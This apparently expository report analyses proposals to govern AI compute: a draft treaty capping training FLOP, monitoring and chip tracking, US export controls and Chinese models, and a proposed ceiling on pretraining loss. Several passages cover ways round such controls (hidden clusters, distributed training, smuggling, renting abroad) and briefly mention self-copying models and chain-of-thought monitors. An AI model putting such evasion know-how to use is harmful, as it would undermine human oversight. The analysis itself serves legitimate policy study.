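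Later writers have mostly defended thresholds in a limited role. Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds if regulators also test models' capabilities and monitor the models after release. Ansari considers thresholds a useful first screen, but not enough on their own. If a screen catches a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, and the EU can still designate a dangerous model that the screen misses. Hooker's objection is much more serious for a cap, because a misplaced cap either forbids harmless models or permits dangerous ones.

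### How one proposed cap would work

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want governments to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. Under the draft treaty in their report, the United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council by consensus. A technical body would carry out the rules and could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but it would need the council's approval to keep the change for more than 30 days.

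The treaty's limits on training depend on the total compute of each run:

| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

For a run in the middle range, the developer would have to submit its code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

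Countries would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find and register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would record where the chips are, how many there are, their serial numbers and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and ask permission before moving chips. They would also have to keep these clusters in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

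The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years for 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore easily do a small training run, but a forbidden one would be impractical. A lower limit would be safer, but it would affect more ordinary owners and require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

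Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. There they could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared calculations to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members.

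Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models with the same 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after four years 16 chips could do in nine days what takes them two years now. The treaty would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and faster AI chips, but not research on specific applications such as drug discovery. A division of the technical body would decide which of the covered research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

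The cap is very low compared with current practice. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best model allowed under the cap would have about three times the reducible loss of the best model trained with Grok 4's compute. But people could keep using models that existed before the treaty, so at first they would lose future improvements rather than existing abilities. Developers might also train new models on the outputs of these older, larger models, unless the technical body left distillation off its list of approved techniques.

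Existing chips would remain usable too, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier for a country to break out of the treaty. At the speed they assume for the 16-chip cluster, a site with 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. They considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries much more time to react, but judged that good monitoring and readiness to enforce the treaty would be enough. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting the project by other means.

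### What would make the cap unworkable

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from applying such a cap later, even if they wanted to. Barnett also works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty. The list rates how hard each development would be to reverse:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
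| Continued algorithmic progress | Losing track of existing chips | Tampering with chip monitoring |
| New kinds of AI that need little training compute, or dangerous abilities gained through inference | Losing track of new chip production | AI companies' political influence |
| Training a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread over many small sites | States refusing inspections |
| Releasing a catastrophically dangerous model | Failure of restrictions on research | Lack of deterrence |
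| Releasing a model that can survive and copy itself without human help | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Changes in world politics | |

Three of the five developments in the first column concern models that already exist. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe itself, help build one that can, or become able to do either after someone modifies it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights (trained parameters) of the leading open models are easy to copy because they take up only about one terabyte. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines. If a government said it had deleted a dangerous model, its rivals could not confirm that every copy was gone.

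In principle, lost chips are easier to recover than lost knowledge, because a government that hid chips could later declare them and inspectors could find others. Distributed training is a less obvious fit for the middle column, since nobody can withdraw a published method. But governments could respond by lowering the size above which clusters must be monitored.

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance which chip sale or model release will make a cap unworkable. The recommended steps include tracking chips, keeping production concentrated and requiring companies to report on their models' abilities. This is a good argument for inexpensive, reversible measures, but a weaker one for the cap itself, because uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous also means that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might give up many benefits for little added safety. Barnett's ratings are judgments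 rather than measurements, and people who doubt that dangerous models are near would see less urgency.

### Finding the chips

A country would not need to hide many chips to break the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The speed they assume for H100s can be used to calculate how long each cluster would take to complete a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

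| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months |

Most computing capacity sits in a few large data centres that intelligence agencies can probably find, but the treaty's success depends on the absolute number of chips outside them. A thousand H100s would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, and in a year they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training took. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few sales records. Even a government that obeys the treaty may not want foreign inspectors inside its military data centres.

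The cap would still have some use. Scher and colleagues set 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expect danger, so a single hidden run slightly above it might do little harm. A secret project would also need skilled researchers, electricity and the silence of everyone involved. The cap seems more likely to prevent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP than to stop every run above 10²⁴.

### Seeing what the chips do

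Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted inference. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables that allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Reinforcement learning may weaken this distinction, because it uses much of its compute to generate attempts, which is a form of inference.

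Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling hardware by how close they are to use. The main monitoring methods are these:

| Method | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now |
| Recognising training from patterns in power, network and chip use | Usable now if operators cooperate |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Usable now for rough detection |
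| Checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute | Needs some engineering |
| Counting FLOP on the chip itself | Needs research and development |

Programs that recognise AI training have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even honest operators could cause many false alarms. For example, if inspectors checked 1,000 workloads, ten of which were training runs, and the program misclassified about 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other workloads. Electricity use is an even less specific sign of training, since climate simulations and other scientific calculations can use power in much the same way.

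A reliable operation counter on each chip would give inspectors much better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but engineers designed its counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The chip would stop working when a licensed amount of compute ran out. Another proposal would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. This would be easier to protect physically, but one successful attack could defeat it. Ansari cites an estimate that counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

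Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more heavily on such hardware. They propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop chips when they reached a FLOP limit, supported by licences and a global chip registry. They would revise the limit by testing how capable models had become for a given amount of compute. Automatic limits could reduce the need for inspectors, but a cap adopted in the next few years would mostly depend on inspections, seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues propose consolidating chips partly for this reason.

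Ansari argues that inspectors need only hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, not hardware that is tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on this principle at nuclear sites. The standard is reasonable if other countries can respond in time, but some forbidden runs would take only hours or days.

### Training across many small sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates constantly, so companies put them close together with fast connections. Distributed training divides the work between distant sites, and newer methods let each site work alone for a while before the sites combine their results. The treaty would prohibit networking small clusters to do forbidden training, but inspectors might never find those clusters.

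One site with 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If training could be split across sites with no loss of efficiency, a hundred such sites could do it in about a week, using chips worth about $50 million in total. Real runs would lose some time to slow connections and coordination. Barnett reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods, but doesn't say how large their runs have been, so this evidence doesn't show how close they are to 10²⁴ FLOP.

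The treaty also limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so if every site held a full copy of the model, it could have at most 80 billion parameters. The optimal size for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP under the corrected Chinchilla formula is only slightly larger, at 96 billion parameters, so the limit would do little to stop such a run. It would hinder a run of 10²⁵ FLOP more, since the optimal size is then 310 billion parameters. Developers could partly get around the limit by using less precise numbers or splitting a model between sites.

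Barnett suggests lowering the limits on cluster size or memory, having internet providers help spot suspicious traffic, and gathering intelligence. Smaller clusters would be harder to find, and watching internet traffic would extend surveillance to many people who have nothing to do with AI.

### Limits on inference

A cap on training does not stop people from using existing models in dangerous ways. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable because existing models did not clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved since then, so the assumption needs checking again. If it no longer holds, a treaty would also have to restrict inference, and Barnett describes two ways to enforce this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models.

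Large-scale inference would mostly run on clusters that inspectors already monitor. But the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they could fit within the memory limit for an unmonitored cluster. A small group could run a dangerous model of that size without breaking any hardware rule, though a cluster of 16 chips couldn't run many copies at once.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examines 20 ways to govern inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that companies already sell or use. Cloud companies, for example, could verify their customers' identities and record how much computing each customer uses. Monitoring inference takes more work than monitoring training, because a company may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. A user can also spread suspicious requests over several accounts.

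The companies' cooperation matters more than the technology. Ansari finds no method adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to deceive inspectors, for example about which model it is using. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove restrictions built into it, although controls on the platform that runs it may remain. The readiness ratings are partly subjective. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and gave five of them the same rating.

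Inference controls are therefore most useful against ordinary customers of cooperative companies. Once someone has released a model's weights, governments have few ways to control its use on private hardware. This supports Barnett's view that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than controlling its use.

### Cost, surveillance and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. Users would lose less because they could keep using existing models, but companies have built data centres in the expectation of better models, and much of that investment could lose its value.

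The treaty would give governments new powers to track chips, inspect training data and interview researchers. Monitoring inference would be more intrusive still, because questions to a model can reveal a person's health, politics or business plans. Scher and colleagues propose strictly limiting what inspectors may look at and recording their access to data. They also cite precedents such as the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, though those plants are few and have one main purpose, while people use AI chips for many kinds of private work. In the United States, restrictions on research would also raise constitutional questions that were left unsettled under the older rules on nuclear secrets.

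Another objection is that a cap would concentrate power. The United States and China would control the executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, while other countries would accept inspections under rules they had less say in. Barnett advises renting chips to small buyers through large cloud companies instead of selling them the chips. This would make the chips easier to track but leave those buyers more dependent on a few firms.

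Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely soon, since the treaty's powers look modest compared with that control. If superintelligence is distant or impossible, governments would gain the new powers without preventing a greater concentration of power elsewhere. The treaty's supporters and critics therefore disagree about how likely superintelligence is as well as how much to trust governments.

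The paper proposing the treaty acknowledges that there is no political will for it. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and argues that one country can't solve the problem alone. It estimates that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another developer reached the same level.

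## Chinese developers under chip export controls

No country has tried a cap like the one in the draft treaty. The closest thing to a test is the US export controls that have restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. They limit the number and quality of chips Chinese developers can buy, but not the total FLOP of a training run, so a company with few chips can still finish a large run if it is willing to wait.

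### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | The US bars Nvidia's best AI chips, including the H100, but not the H800, a version with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The US bars the H800 too |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a successor to the H100 |
| January 2026 | The US starts to review applications for H200 exports case by case |
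| November 2026 | The US restricts the renting of chips in other countries to Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops its licensed sales to China |

Even the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the US never allowed sales of the generation in between. The January rule limited shipments to China to half the quantity shipped to American customers and required an independent laboratory in the US to test the chips, among other conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

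Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to about 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. China's own policy caused part of its chip shortage in 2026. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports.

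### What DeepSeek did with its chips

DeepSeek released its language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a few weeks later. Training V3 reportedly took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and cost about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Three methods helped keep the cost that low.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule C = 6ND the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much. But the chips still have to store all 671 billion parameters and send each token to whichever chips hold its experts. Slow links between chips make sending tokens harder,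 and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes ways to exchange data while the chips keep calculating.

The second method saves memory. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and for long texts these results can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses them by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same memory can hold results for up to 15 times as much text. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it also makes the long attempts in RL cheaper.

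DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and the chips can process roughly twice as many per second. Low precision eases a shortage of chips but would not help under a cap measured in FLOP, because the number of operations stays the same. Using only a few experts per token helps in both cases.

The $5.5 million covers only the training of V3 itself. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei accepts the figure but notes that it excludes research and development. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which would have cost around $1 billion. If each chip were as fast as an H800, together they could have trained V3 in about 56 hours.

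### The models that followed

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many Chinese and American models and scored them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
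| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

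The Chinese models in this table improved by 15 points in 13 months, although their training compute less than doubled. That is about as fast as the world's best models, which have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Part of the gain came from reasoning. R1 scored nine points more than V3 with about a fifth more training compute, but it uses more inference compute for each answer.

Chinese developers have since released much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By contrast, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, says that its August model, GLM-5.3, has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains come from post-training (quoted in noze, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

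Huawei's chips can run DeepSeek's models, but training demands more of chips and the connections between them. K3's size does not show whether Moonshot trained it on Chinese chips, Nvidia chips in China or chips rented abroad. The US has less power to limit Moonshot's compute if the company used Chinese chips than if it rented American ones.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding an older leading model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI uses its index for this, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026).

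| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | The best open model with the best earlier models, many subjects, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading models, several subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, several subjects | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months |

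Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from a generous test. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the last date when the best model overall was no better than that day's best open model. The open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If its score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which the leading models gain in about seven months at their recent pace. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models sometimes hold back their best ones.

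An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while the Chinese company Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as an online service. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In AISI's earlier tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months, so the lag has narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking.

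A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability. On one index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?* The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found an even bigger difference. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test with 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. By October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model for hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in that field at six to seven months.

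### Compute and knowledge from outside the budget

These lags are not good evidence about compute budgets, because Chinese developers had several sources of chips besides those the controls were meant to leave them. Many companies bought chips before each ban took effect. Amodei thinks that DeepSeek's H800s probably arrived before October 2023. If so, the controls had hardly limited the most famous example of efficiency under scarcity.

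Smuggling is harder to measure. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, including some H100s, which nobody could legally export to China, although Nvidia has stated that DeepSeek's work complied with the controls. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported a US investigation that covered possible help with chip smuggling, but gave no number of chips. Amodei argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. If he is right, smuggling could supply enough chips for a training run like V3's but not for the largest American runs.

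Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the US controls, had advised that they did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

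The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, 750 chips could repeat the V3 training run in about five months but would need more than 60 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company that split a run across several of them would still face the same total limit.

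Rented compute may have been much larger than licensed sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's annualised licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. The forecast is only a rough guide to the scale of rented compute because the rules also require licences for exports to five other countries, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

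Chinese developers may have used distillation to learn from American models. Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek did this. The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain why K3 trails so far in writing exploits. American companies block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on their models' outputs would learn little about it. The explanation is plausible, but a model with less training in hacking would show the same weakness. Developers can also distill their own models, and DeepSeek's technical report has a section on distilling R1 into V3. If Chinese developers did distill American models, some of their progress depended on American companies' compute, which the controls don't restrict.

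### Did scarcity make Chinese AI efficient?

One reading is that the chip shortage forced Chinese developers to become efficient, so the budget failed. V3's methods for coping with slow links fit this account, as does the small growth in training compute. The later models are also useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The later models are often cheap, too. For hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a price of $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

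Amodei argues instead that DeepSeek's gains were ordinary. He guesses that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones from 7 to 10 months earlier should have cost a quarter to a third as much to train. He also judges V3 to be worse than those models by roughly a factor of two, so about an eighth of their cost would be normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from that period, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because he wants stricter controls on a competitor's country, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's costs. But public estimates fit his account of V3. The model used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute 21 months later and scored higher, which requires efficiency to improve by only about threefold a year or somewhat more.

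Amodei's curve fits the later models less well. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as GPT-5 less than six months after it, apparently with about an eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, as on his curve, that reduction should have taken 21 months. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute could be far off, and distillation, longer reasoning or tuning to public tests could explain some of the difference. Even so, Chinese developers have probably done better than Amodei's trend. Chip scarcity need not be the reason, because OpenAI, which had far more chips, made gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as the Chinese models of that time used, and it scored close to several of them.

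Amodei's stronger point is that rivals with more chips can use the same methods. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a developer with a tenth of a rival's chips still has a tenth of its effective compute. Companies with more chips will then use the added efficiency to train better models instead of buying fewer chips. Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American is consistent with this. But better methods also help developers with fewer chips reach a given ability sooner, so export controls can preserve a lead without keeping a particular dangerous ability from China for long.

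The evidence that export controls have preserved an American lead is weak, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, which could also explain a lead. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected rising spending to quickly end the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models. By mid-2026 that period had not ended, and Chinese developers were still only months behind. His view that chips will decide who stays at the frontier may still be right, because Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad for nearly all of that time.

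In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave a safety reason for wanting a US lead. With a two-year lead, he said, US companies might spend six months making their systems safe and still be in front. A six-month delay would use up most or all of the lead as measured in 2026.

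## Limits on capability and pace instead of compute

In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on how capable a trained model may be, or on how soon a company may use it, rather than on the compute used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a ceiling on how well a model may predict text. His colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Both companies had already held back some of their own work that year, and both said they had lost ground to rivals as a result.

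### A ceiling on loss

Pachocki made his proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November. In his view, pretraining creates abilities that are hard to predict, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw them out. He therefore wants developers to track the pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, and is the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

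| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do | Typical probability of the correct next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A later model: solutions to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown new abilities, which Pachocki expects | 50 to 51% |

The last column is derived from the published values. OpenAI takes the measurements on its own internal code, and code is easier to predict than ordinary prose. That is one likely reason the values are far below the losses of about 1.9 in the Chinchilla calculations.

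Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened when OpenAI upgraded to a model at 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and after the upgrade the answers suddenly started coming one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because that field has often missed simple ideas for years. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to earlier investments in research and compute, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

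He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to name a concrete milestone in advance, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He doesn't give a value for the first limit or a test that the new monitors would have to pass.

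### What a loss ceiling would miss

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap but not a loss ceiling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer under a constant compute cap can still halve its reducible loss in about three and a half years. A developer under a loss ceiling would have to stop when it reached the ceiling, however little compute it had used. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter. But better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed to reach the ceiling every year, so regulators would have to watch more and more developers.

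A loss ceiling is also easier to apply during training than a test of abilities. Developers can measure the loss throughout a run and stop before it gets too low, but many abilities only show up after further training and careful testing.

The main weakness of a ceiling on loss is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. Yet GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A ceiling set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's gains from RL and reasoning models. A developer that reached such a ceiling today would have a strong incentive to move its compute into those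 methods.

It is also unclear to what extent a lower loss causes new abilities. OpenAI's mathematical results came at 0.76, but as thezvi points out, everything else about the models was improving at the same time. The newsletter also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known this in advance, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A ceiling in that range would be a reasonable precaution if the next abilities could be dangerous, but it can't be justified by a forecast of those abilities.

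No one knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data either. Pachocki expects that near this floor, small falls in loss will reflect large gains in intelligence. Suppose a developer wants to cut its loss from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.50, its reducible loss (the part above the floor) has to fall from 0.26 to 0.19, which takes about 6 times the compute on the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the floor is 0.60, the reducible loss has to fall from 0.16 to 0.09, which takes about 25 times as much. These figures are only illustrative, since the formula comes from other data, but they show that regulators could badly misjudge how much progress a given ceiling allows.

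### Comparing laboratories

A common ceiling needs a measure that is comparable across companies. Perplexity isn't, partly because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens and another splits the same code into 200 longer ones. A model with an average loss of 0.80 on the 250 tokens has a total loss of 200, and so does a model with an average loss of 1.00 on the 200 tokens. The two models predict the code equally well, but a ceiling that required a loss of at least 0.90 per token would forbid only the first.

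Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests using bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens (and by ln 2, to convert it to bits). Both models in the example have about 0.29 bits per byte. thezvi quotes Suleyman's announcement that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. These two figures can be compared directly because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman calls a special case.

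Tokenizers may even affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and the graph may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, GPT-5.2 may be further ahead of GPT-4 in pretraining than it appears on the graph. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

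The choice of test data matters as well. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it isn't better at anything else. Pachocki also warns that the measure is misleading for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their training data makes their predictions of code a poor guide to their general abilities. To stay under a binding ceiling, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

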